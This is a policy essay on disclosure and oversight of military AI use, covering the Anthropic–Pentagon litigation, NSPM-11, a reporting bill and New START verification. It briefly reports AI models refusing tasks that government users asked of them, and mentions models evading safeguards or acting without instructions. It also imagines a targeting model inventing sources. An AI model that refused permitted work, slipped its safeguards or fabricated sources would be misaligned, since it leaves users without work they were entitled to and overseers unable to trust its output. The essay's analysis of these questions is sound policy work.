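In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company, without a fair procedure, for criticising it in public. Michael's emails hurt the government's case. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memorandum, he wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The government was also still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

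On 25 September the appeals court ruled the other way, upholding the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to exclude a supplier that refused to allow certain uses, and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation.

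Supporters of the government focus on control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Anthropic answers that it never tried to control an operation. Amodei had said publicly that the department makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

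The appeals court's worry about refusals is more reasonable than the accusation of sabotage. A model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, even if the developer can no longer access it. But the refusals that the government cited in San Francisco happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov. The government also conceded there that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The risk of refusals is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it doesn't justify calling Anthropic a saboteur. An early analysis in Lawfare similarly granted that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability but doubted that the law allowed the designation.

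Both rulings stand for now. Lin's ruling struck down Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and one designation. The other designation, upheld in Washington, keeps Claude out of the military's systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

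The public has learned more about the terms on which the US military uses a language model from the lawsuit than from any reporting duty. Much of what is known about Claude Gov's monitoring comes from evidence that Anthropic filed to clear its name.

### "Lawful operational use" and NSPM-11

In May 2026, during the litigation, the department announced agreements with eight other companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", as Vincent reports. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

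That phrase makes a supplier less useful as a source of information. A company that has banned a particular use has a reason to ask whether the customer is respecting the ban. If the contract allows everything lawful, the company can only ask whether a use was legal, and the department's lawyers decide that using facts the company doesn't have. Because the work is spread over eight companies, none of them can be sure whether a targeting cell used its model or a competitor's. The department does have good reasons to want several suppliers after depending so heavily on one.

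In June, NSPM-11 went further by requiring agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum's order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies also applies to subcontractors, so it would cover a company that supplies its model through partners, as Anthropic did.

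Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes this as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower, because it forbids a company from having the capability to prevent use, and a contract clause is not obviously a capability, particularly if the company can't enforce it. A cautious supplier would still read it as Crowell & Moring does, since the agency decides what counts as a pattern of bad conduct.

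The public text of NSPM-11 does not prohibit a supplier from monitoring its model or reporting on it. It calls for systems whose "operation and outcomes" can be monitored, though presumably by the government. The safeguards in the commercial Claude would probably break the rule on a military network, because they can intervene. A monitor like Claude Gov's, which records scores and cannot block anything, would comply. The rule is therefore compatible with a disclosure duty. But it removes a supplier's strongest means of getting answers, the threat to switch the model off, and a company that published its concerns about a military customer would risk its contract.

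### Microsoft's review of an Israeli unit

A 2025 case shows what a supplier can find out when a customer's data is on the supplier's cloud. In August, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again.

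Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so the reviewers did not open the unit's files and worked instead from the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the journalists' account, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

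Microsoft confirmed something useful without reading any intercepted calls, which is encouraging for anyone who wants suppliers to report on volume and general purpose. The case gives less reason to think that suppliers would notice a problem unprompted. The earlier review had found nothing, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had drawn on sources and information that Microsoft could not reach. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Dutch centre within days of the first article, so the customer had largely left by the time Microsoft acted.

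Microsoft was dealing with a foreign ministry on commercial terms that prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and it could tell the public what it had done. If it found something similar in its work on the Pentagon's classified networks, secrecy law would restrict what it could publish, and under NSPM-11 it should not be able to disable the service without the government's approval.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

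In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to write reporting rules for companies that have AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, these companies would have to describe their security practices and who has access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that someone would need to copy the model. They would also have to disclose break-ins and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions.

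The companies would certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

This would be a useful law. Regular certification should stop companies from filing one report and then neglecting it. The $100 million threshold makes sense for a bill about the largest AI developers, though a small company that sells one targeting model could fall below it.

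But all of the required information goes from the companies to the Pentagon. It concerns the companies' conduct and their models' faults, and none of the reported requirements would require the department to disclose how it uses the models. A company could comply fully with the bill without revealing, or even knowing, whether its model had ever recommended a target, although Vincent writes that the bill would use the department's purchasing power to promote transparency about the military's AI use.

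The seven-day deadline also has a gap on classified networks, where it matters most. A developer that can't see prompts there can't discover strange behaviour, so the deadline starts running only if the military tells the company. Suppose a model on a secret network begins inventing sources for its target reports. If the analysts notice and stop trusting it but nobody tells the developer, the developer can keep truthfully certifying every 90 days that it knows of no such problem. The bill would work better if the department had to report faults to the developer.

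### What a duty in the other direction would need

Under Gillibrand's earlier bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, Congress would also learn of suppliers' incidents, but only through the department. Contractors would report some incidents to the department within 72 hours and others within seven days, and the Secretary would then have seven days to notify the Armed Services committees, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

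To disclose the military's use of its model, a supplier would need records of that use. The text published by the U.S. Senate would require logs good enough for oversight and investigation before the department approves a high-consequence use. A law could also require that the company, or an inspector with a clearance, receive regular totals from those logs. Claude Gov's risk scores suggest how this might work, since software already produces them and someone could total them by month and type of task without reading any prompts. The scores would need checking, because a system tuned to catch civilian misuse of a chatbot might rate every legitimate military prompt as dangerous.

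The duty would also have to cover companies other than the model's developer. In the arrangement that brought Claude to the military, Anthropic knew the model, Palantir knew the software around it, and a cloud provider may have had the best figures on how much the model was used. A law that named only the developer would put the duty on the company that knows least about what the model is used for. The integrator, which connects the model to the maps and target lists, would be a better source.

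A company would then need permission to report and protection from retaliation. The law could name recipients with security clearance, such as the defence committees, and state that reporting to them breaks neither secrecy rules nor the contract. In public, a company might be able to publish only rough totals, as internet companies do when they report the number of surveillance orders in wide bands. The law should also explicitly forbid the department from cancelling a company's contract or designating the company a supply-chain risk because of a report, since few companies would rely on a general assurance after what happened to Anthropic.

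It has recently become harder for companies to disclose information directly to Congress. Crowell & Moring reported that on 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House and their contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, and the order extends to subcontractors. A company would therefore have to alert its government customer before answering a senator's question about its model. A statute could require reports on a fixed schedule, without a request from Congress, but the executive might still claim privilege over some of the contents.

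Hegseth's main complaint was that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. A duty to report would not give a supplier a veto, especially if the report went to a committee after the event. Companies would still be imperfect informants because they want the next contract. With eight of them competing, the one that reports least may look like the easiest to work with. A uniform legal duty would reduce the temptation to underreport, because no company could promise silence to win a contract.

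Even a well-written duty on suppliers would miss some models. Under NSPM-11, agencies are to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products, and may build their own where commercial ones are unsuitable. If an army downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer may never find out.

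## The national-security objections to disclosure

Opponents would raise six main objections to any law requiring an army or its suppliers to report on military AI: disclosure would help an enemy find countermeasures, individually harmless facts would together reveal a secret, rivals would disclose nothing in return, reporting would slow adoption, named suppliers would become targets, and the constitution leaves military secrets to the executive. Nearly all of these objections are stronger against publishing information than against giving it to overseers with a security clearance.

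### Capabilities and countermeasures

An enemy that learns where a targeting system fails can hide its forces there. Even confirming a single success or failure can reveal how a system works. The D.C. Circuit made a version of this argument in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA) for intercepting their international messages, and the government refused to confirm or deny the interceptions. The court accepted the refusal, reasoning that if a foreign organisation had written to several of the plaintiffs, learning whose messages the NSA had intercepted could show it which circuits the agency was monitoring. By the same logic, an army that confirmed its software had found one hidden launcher and missed another would reveal which camouflage works.

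The best reply is that the intelligence agencies already publish annual statistics on their use of surveillance powers. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report* describes the edition for 2025. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, notes that one programme of warrantless surveillance targeted nearly 300,000 foreigners abroad in 2024. That total doesn't reveal whether any particular foreign official was a target. Congress has also required the executive to review important rulings of the secret surveillance court for release, and the public has learned a good deal from the redacted versions about programmes that the government had hidden for years.

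The national-security objection holds for details that would tell an enemy how to escape detection, but not for yearly totals or, usually, the existence of a type of system. Sharing the details only with cleared overseers leaves the risk of a leak, but a few dozen committee members and staff would add little to the risk from Maven's tens of thousands of existing users.

### When monitoring reveals too much

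Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned the conflict between checking and exposure into a mathematical theory. State B could secretly build a new weapon, and state A wants to be sure that it doesn't. They can make a deal in which B abstains and lets A monitor it, and A gives B better terms in whatever they are arguing about. B will keep to the deal only if cheating costs it at least as much as it gains:

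δ × (λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here τ is the probability that A detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ is the probability that the attempt succeeds in that period. S is the total the two sides save by having a deal instead of a war or an arms race, and A can offer B up to S as a reward. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished it, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts later payoffs. B loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

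L is the lowest τ that satisfies this condition. With invented values of S = 3, G = 10, k = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, L is about 36 percent when λ is 0.2. If B can work a little faster, so that λ rises to 0.3, L increases to about 75 percent.

But A's inspectors also learn other things, such as where B keeps its air defences. The more they see, the better A would do in a war, and above some level of monitoring A would prefer to exploit what it has learned and abandon the deal. Call the highest level that is still safe for B H. When A can't see enough through its own spying, a deal is possible only if

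L ≤ H

If state A needs a 75 percent chance of catching state B cheating, but inspections that thorough would expose B's air defences, the two cannot reach an agreement even if both want one. If inspections did not expose military information of this kind, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

Coe and Vaynman's best illustration is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The case supports the objection, since Iraq had a real reason for secrecy even when it had no weapons to hide.

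The theory assumes that both sides know how much monitoring will reveal, but with AI they probably don't. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a state handing over data today has to consider what a rival could infer from it with future software. The state will therefore assume the worst and offer less, which will leave the rival less sure and lead it to ask for more. As a result, better analysis can make agreement harder. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same basic point about satellites and AI as monitoring tools.

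Coe and Vaynman wrote about rival states, but for any recipient one can make the same comparison between the least information it needs to do its job and the most it can safely have. A cleared committee can safely have much more than the public or a foreign government.

### Deployments, error rates and system instructions

The number of deployments is fairly safe to publish. If an army announced that it had 40 AI targeting systems in service, a rival would learn little more than roughly how much it relied on them. The total would therefore give voters and legislators what they need without endangering security. A weekly count for each region would be riskier, because a sudden rise could warn of an attack. A treaty limiting the number would be much harder, because the other side would want to check it. Coe and Vaynman observe that warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons because they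 are large and look nothing like civilian goods. A targeting model is a file on a server, and to count the copies, inspectors would need access to secret networks that hold much of the army's other information.

It is harder to decide whether to disclose a model's error rate in targeting. An average, such as "correct 85 percent of the time", would be fairly safe to publish but wouldn't help an overseer much. The overseer needs to know if accuracy falls sharply in snow, as it reportedly did in Maven's early tests, but an enemy could use the same information to decide when to move its tanks. The breakdown by conditions should therefore go only to cleared overseers, though the public could perhaps be told whether the system passed or failed a fixed standard.

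System instructions are the standing text that a deployer gives a language model before any user types a question. They might specify which intelligence sources to trust, when to express doubt and what to refuse. An overseer would want to check that a targeting assistant is told to flag uncertain identifications. An enemy with the same text could forge a message that appeared to come from a trusted source. The text can't be made less precise, as a count can, without losing most of its value, so full publication almost certainly fails the test. A cleared inspector could still read it, and an army could publish the passages that only restate the laws of war.

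### What is different about AI models

An enemy can't normally buy the guidance system of an American missile, but it may be able to subscribe to a model closely related to the one in an American targeting system. Once it knows the model's name, it can privately test thousands of deceptions on the related model. This is a good argument against publishing the exact version, but a weaker one against naming the company, because the Pentagon has already announced which eight companies supply its classified networks, and a competent intelligence service would test all their products.

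Every copy of a model also shares its weaknesses. If a pattern of paint makes one copy of a vision model mistake a tank for a lorry, it will probably fool all the others immediately. Publishing an unrepaired flaw could therefore do more harm than publishing a fault in one batch of shells. The shared risk is also a reason to warn the provider and the model's other users quickly and confidentially.

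An army can also change its use of AI overnight, by installing an update that makes the previous day's declaration wrong. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state that can arm faster has a higher λ and needs closer monitoring, which makes a treaty harder to reach. Frequent updates also make a yearly domestic report less useful, but they make old information safer to release, because an enemy learns less from the error rate of a model the army has replaced. The enemy may still learn something, since a successor trained on similar data can have similar weaknesses.

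### The mosaic argument

In *Halkin*, the D.C. Circuit compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic", in which thousands of harmless pieces together reveal a secret. For military AI, the pieces might be a contract notice, a job advertisement, a data centre's electricity use and a monthly count of tokens. An analyst could combine them to work out which command relies on which model, and when that command is unusually busy.

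AI makes it easier to piece together sensitive information from harmless disclosures. Simmons, a statistician at the Department of Homeland Security, argues in the thesis *Leaving the FOIA Window Open* that Congress designed the Freedom of Information Act for paper records, and that AI can now combine bulk data releases to expose things nobody meant to disclose. Daley gives examples from AI itself: patterns in chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing supply is, and a series of bare compliance statements may show how often a laboratory runs experiments. In 2008, the Federation of American Scientists reported, the US Navy told officials who write its classification guides to consider "classification by compilation", which means treating a collection as secret even though no single item in it is.

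Critics of the mosaic theory accept that individually harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. The legal scholar David Pozen traced its history in the Yale Law Journal in 2005 and found that the government applies it in ways nobody can disprove. Any fact might be the missing piece, and a judge who doesn't know the other pieces can't rule that out. The argument applies equally well to a strike plan and a canteen menu, so it doesn't help anyone decide which of them to withhold.

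*Halkin* shows how far the state secrets privilege can extend. One of the two NSA programmes in the case, SHAMROCK, had collected telegrams entering and leaving the country with the help of three telegraph companies. Because so much about it was already public, the trial judge ordered the government to say whether it had collected the plaintiffs' messages. The appeals court reversed that order and upheld the secrecy.

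The mosaic argument is a good reason to publish fewer, coarser or later figures, but not to withhold them all, unless the official making it can describe the secret that the figures would reveal when combined with other information. American rules already include a similar requirement. According to Perlin (2020), an official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. In freedom-of-information cases, however, courts generally accept an agency's sworn explanation if it is "logical and plausible", which critics call "super-deference".

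The objection to disclosing military AI use to cleared overseers is that a spy who stole a complete inventory would save years of work collecting the information piece by piece. But the Pentagon is already compiling such an inventory for its own use, and it can let a committee's staff read it in a secure room.

### How well officials judge what must be secret

The arguments about countermeasures and mosaics both depend on officials knowing which facts are dangerous to disclose. Most of the best-known figures on over-classification measure errors in labelling and procedure, and a document with such errors may still contain information that needs to be secret. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of 161 classified documents. The most common was a missing list of sources.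 An older Pentagon inspector general's review found discrepancies in at least 70 percent of documents, but the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticises it for treating classification mainly as a matter of procedure.

Appeals are better evidence, because they involve reconsidering whether the information needs protection. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), made up of officials from several departments, hears the final appeals when an agency refuses to declassify a document. In the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, the panel reviewed 33 documents, released 20 in full and six in part, and kept seven secret. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) reports a similar record for 1996 to 2015, when the panel released more information from over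 1,800 of some 2,400 documents.

The record shows that agencies keep secrets long after a panel of their own colleagues would release them. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on agencies to publish AI records once the danger has passed. The three-quarters figure can't be applied to military secrets in general, because people appeal over the documents they think they can win, and many of those documents are old. One set concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. About 1,200 appeals were waiting in 2024. At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need more than 80 years to decide them all, though it closes many appeals without a decision.

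Officials also have little help in deciding what to classify in the first place. The oversight office examined nine classification guides and found fault with eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the user.

A separate problem is that officials disclose secrets selectively, when it suits them. Dudding, in the Yale Law Journal, describes how the US government released parts of a secret 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. The partial releases amplified faulty intelligence and false statements, and the war was well under way by the time the public could see the whole estimate, still heavily redacted. The sworn declaration on Grok, which included a count of tokens on a top-secret network, is a smaller example. The government may have decided that winning the case was worth some harm to security. But after publishing the figure to defend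 a supplier's gas turbines, it can't easily argue that the same figure would be too dangerous to publish in an annual report.

### Rivals who disclose nothing in return

If the United States published its military AI uses and China did not, China would gain information without giving anything in return and would have less reason to bargain for it later. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a verifiable agreement in principle before experts can design one, and that this doesn't seem to be the case today. Daley adds a reason specific to AI, which is that a country that expects its lead to become permanent gains nothing from warning its rivals, so the leader has the least incentive to join an agreement.

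Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that a closed country risks more than an open one by accepting the same inspection, and is therefore more likely to refuse. In a country with a free press and civilian-owned facilities, inspectors discover little that newspapers haven't already printed. In a country where the government controls the press and the army runs the sites, they might discover corruption, dissent in the ranks or the true state of the economy. Dual-use technology adds to the difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and closely mixed, inspectors have to look further into matters outside their remit.

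This objection applies to declarations between states and to published details that would give a rival a real advantage, but not to a duty to report to one's own legislature. Malik and colleagues stress that their 72-hour notice needs no treaty and no cooperation from other states, because its purpose is to let a democracy control its own forces. Congress likewise asks the Pentagon for a budget whether or not China publishes an honest one. Even between states the objection isn't decisive. An analysis in War on the Rocks points out that governments have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

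### Slower adoption

An army that takes three months to approve a tool may lose people the tool would have saved. This is the strongest form of the complaint about bureaucracy, and it underlies NSPM-11 and the Pentagon's wartime approach to AI risk. Reporting could also deter officers from using a useful system if they know a committee will read about every failure, and nobody would count the resulting losses.

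How much a reporting duty delays an army depends mostly on when the report is due. A duty to get permission before each use could be disastrous in an air campaign. A notice due days after deployment doesn't delay the deployment, though somebody still has to write it. Malik and colleagues exclude purely defensive tools from their proposal to answer the chilling-effect objection. Lawmakers can also set a threshold, so that a unit reports a new targeting model but not a new spell-checker. For civilian AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds according to a policy's goals and revising them as the technology changes. That approach would suit armies too.

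Patel raises a practical problem that supports the objectors. The usual notification laws are designed for separate events, such as a raid or a covert action, while an AI system that supports commanders may run continuously. No committee could read a report on every decision the system influenced, so Congress would have to define which decisions or incidents require notification.

Secrecy also slows armies down. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes an event where Board members discussed how chronic over-classification hinders sharing intelligence quickly. A unit that can't read another unit's incident reports is likely to repeat the same mistakes. The objection about speed is therefore persuasive against advance approval and reports on individual strikes, but weak against regular reports and notices of major changes.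 Publishing a report takes longer than submitting it confidentially, because someone has to remove the secrets first.

### Suppliers as targets

If the government names a company as the supplier of a targeting model, that company may attract foreign spies, hackers, saboteurs and lawsuits. In *Halkin*, for example, the plaintiffs sued three telegraph companies along with the NSA. A small firm that expected similar trouble might reasonably refuse military work.

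Companies that handle classified information do have security weaknesses. According to ExecutiveGov, a GAO report found that the agency inspecting cleared contractors recorded 815 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2025. But nearly 60 percent of the violations were "data spills", in which classified material ended up on an unclassified system. These spills were failures inside the companies and aren't evidence that publicity led to any attack.

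The objection to naming suppliers no longer applies to the largest AI companies, because their names are already public. There is a stronger case for withholding the names of small subcontractors, the addresses of data centres and the identities of the people who work there. A law could keep those details out of the public version and still give them to a cleared committee. The danger of lawsuits is a weaker reason for secrecy, since the companies in *Halkin* were accused of helping the government spy on its own citizens.

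### The executive's control of military secrets

The constitutional objection concerns who decides on disclosure, so unlike the others it applies even where disclosure would be harmless. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court traced the president's power to control access to national security information mainly to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. On this view, Congress can ask for military secrets but can't compel the president to hand them over. *Halkin* similarly limits the role of the courts. The judges called the state secrets privilege "absolute", said courts owe the executive the "utmost deference" and thought them badly equipped to review what intelligence agencies classify.

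In *Halkin*, however, private citizens sued the government without a statute that required the NSA to answer. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Egan* that judges are reluctant to interfere in military affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". In practice, presidents have worked under laws on reporting covert actions for decades, though some reserved a right to withhold information in exceptional cases. The government has also released surveillance-court rulings after Congress required it to review them for declassification.

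The objection is strongest against a law that would force the president to publish the details of a current operation, and quite weak against regular, confidential reports to committees that already receive secrets. Its strength is uncertain for requirements between those two, and a president could exploit that uncertainty by delaying a notice and leaving Congress to decide whether to go to court or cut the budget. Other constitutions set different limits. The British Parliament could simply legislate, as it did in 2013 when it strengthened its intelligence committee.

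### Cleared overseers and the double black box

Most of these objections are much weaker when the recipient has a clearance, so confidential oversight is a plausible compromise, but it may not be enough. *The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gives the best reason for doubt. It describes national-security AI as one closed box inside another. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps out journalists, most courts and the public. The inner box is the AI model, whose reasoning even its users often can't follow.

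Secrecy and the opacity of AI systems make each other worse. Secrecy leaves oversight to a small group of insiders, chiefly government lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees, who can't fully understand the system they oversee. A lawyer asked to approve it may be unable to trace the data that a private contractor used to train it. A committee may not know which incidents to investigate, because it may not find out that analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report or that a model contributed to a strike on civilians. In an ordinary field, outside researchers could test the product and warn the overseers, but here secrecy keeps them away. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, for the digital-rights group EFF, similarly complains that secrecy can hide a model's mistakes and invented facts from the public, as well as illegal acts.

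Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses, require reports modelled on those for covert action, and create a joint congressional committee on AI. She also wants the executive to explain publicly why it uses AI in military decisions and how it complies with international law. Patel agrees with much of this but doubts that members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to assess the information they would receive, and thinks the public explanations could be boilerplate.

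Deeks's argument is right about the outer box, but the inner box is less opaque than the metaphor suggests. Nobody fully understands how a human analyst recognises a tank in a photograph, but an army can still measure how often the analyst is wrong. It can also measure a model's error rate by running it on thousands of images with known answers. With those results, broken down by conditions, an overseer can judge whether the system is fit for use without knowing what happens inside it, but the model's name and a description of its purpose aren't enough to make that judgement.

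Confidential reports would therefore have to include test results and failures, which a committee most needs to see but which are also among the items the military has most reason to keep from an enemy. The committee would also need its own technical staff, because error rates are easy to misread and the officials presenting them will usually want the system to continue. Public information would still have a role. Deeks describes two cases in which an agency changed its plans for AI after a public outcry, which could not have happened if only cleared overseers had known about the plans.

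## Verified declarations in arms control treaties

States have sometimes disclosed military secrets to the rivals best placed to exploit them. From 2011 to 2022, the United States and Russia told each other twice a year how many nuclear warheads they had on the missiles at each of their bases. Diplomats call such reports declarations. A state makes them to other states or to an international body, and they cover its holdings, facilities or activities. Under each agreement in the table, the recipient had some right to check the declarations.

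| | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention | US Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Long-range missiles, launchers, bombers and deployed warheads | Chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and industry handling certain chemicals | Civilian nuclear research, manufacturing, mining and exports |
| How often | Twice a year, plus notices of changes | On joining, then yearly | Yearly, with quarterly reports on exports |
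| To whom | The other party | An international body in The Hague and, through it, other members | The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna |
| How the recipient checks | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Routine inspections, and challenge inspections on request | Visits, usually at 24 hours' notice |
| Military sites | Covered | Covered, with protection for unrelated secrets | Excluded if the US so decides |
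| Record | Inspections ended in 2020; expired in 2026 | Members destroyed their declared stocks; some hid others | In force since 2009 |

### How New START counted warheads

New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show how many warheads each missile carries, so the two sides also needed declarations.

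Under New START, the United States and Russia each declared twice a year their total number of deployed warheads, the numbers on land-based and submarine missiles, and the number at each base, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). Between these declarations, each side notified the other whenever a missile moved or changed status. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, so each side could follow individual weapons. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, which gave the United States time to watch for it by satellite. By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notifications, or nearly six a day, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in an international law journal.

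The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the inspections. Each side could make 18 a year at short notice, ten of them at operational bases. When inspectors arrived at one of those bases, they got a list of how many re-entry vehicles were on each missile. A re-entry vehicle is the casing that protects a single warhead as it returns through the atmosphere. The inspectors picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, provided the inspectors could still count them.

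Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it makes large-scale cheating risky. Suppose that one missile in ten carries an undeclared extra warhead and the inspectors choose at random. The chance that ten inspections catch at least one of these missiles is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

Over two years it rises to about 88 percent. The inspectors would probably miss two or three overloaded missiles in a force of hundreds, but so few would hardly change the military balance.

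Both sides fully used their inspection rights. Together they had carried out 328 inspections by early 2023, almost exactly the total that 18 a year each would produce between February 2011, when the treaty took effect, and March 2020, when the pandemic stopped inspections.

New START's negotiators accepted inaccurate counts for some weapons so that they could be counted at all. A heavy bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, but the treaty counted it as one warhead. Both air forces normally kept these weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on the aircraft to count. The treaty also left out short-range nuclear weapons, in which Russia has a large lead. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that a US official called that lead an "intolerable disadvantage" in February 2026.

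Article VII of New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia, set the confidentiality rules. Each side could publish its own data and both sides' overall totals, but needed the other's agreement to publish anything else it had learned. Site diagrams, coordinates and unique identifiers stayed secret unless both agreed otherwise. The previous treaty, START I, had worked in a similar way. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange* notes that the data exchanged under it was classified and that the public received only aggregate numbers.

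As a result, a Russian officer could know more about American missile bases than an American voter could. New START prioritized informing each country's rival over informing its public because the treaty was meant to reassure the rival.

### Russia's suspension and the treaty's expiry

Verification broke down well before the treaty expired. The United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, and the next day Russia exempted all its sites from them, arguing that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The US government replied that nothing prevented them from coming. In November Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides handled disputes about the treaty. President Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February 2023 but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The notifications stopped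 a week later.

The United States then stopped sharing its own half-yearly data in March and its notifications in June. It still published its overall totals in May, in the interest of transparency.

American intelligence could rule out a large Russian violation without Russia's help, but it needed the declarations and inspections to rule out a small one. In its report on 2024, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits that year, but it could not determine whether Russia had stayed below 1,550 warheads. Russia had reported 1,549 in its last declaration, for September 2022. A single submarine returning from maintenance with its missiles could have put it over the limit.

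New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but the United States never formally answered. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did. According to FAS's *The Aftermath*, the two sides reportedly discussed an informal arrangement, but it was unclear whether it would include any verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warned that losing the treaty's information exchanges and consultative commission would encourage both sides to plan for the worst.

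On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. The same organisation's editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), complains that there were still no negotiations on a successor treaty in December.

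New START is the best evidence that rivals can exchange military secrets safely, but it also shows how such exchanges can end. According to the public record, Russia stopped participating because of its wider conflict with the United States over Ukraine, not because inspectors had learned too much.

### Chemical weapons and managed access

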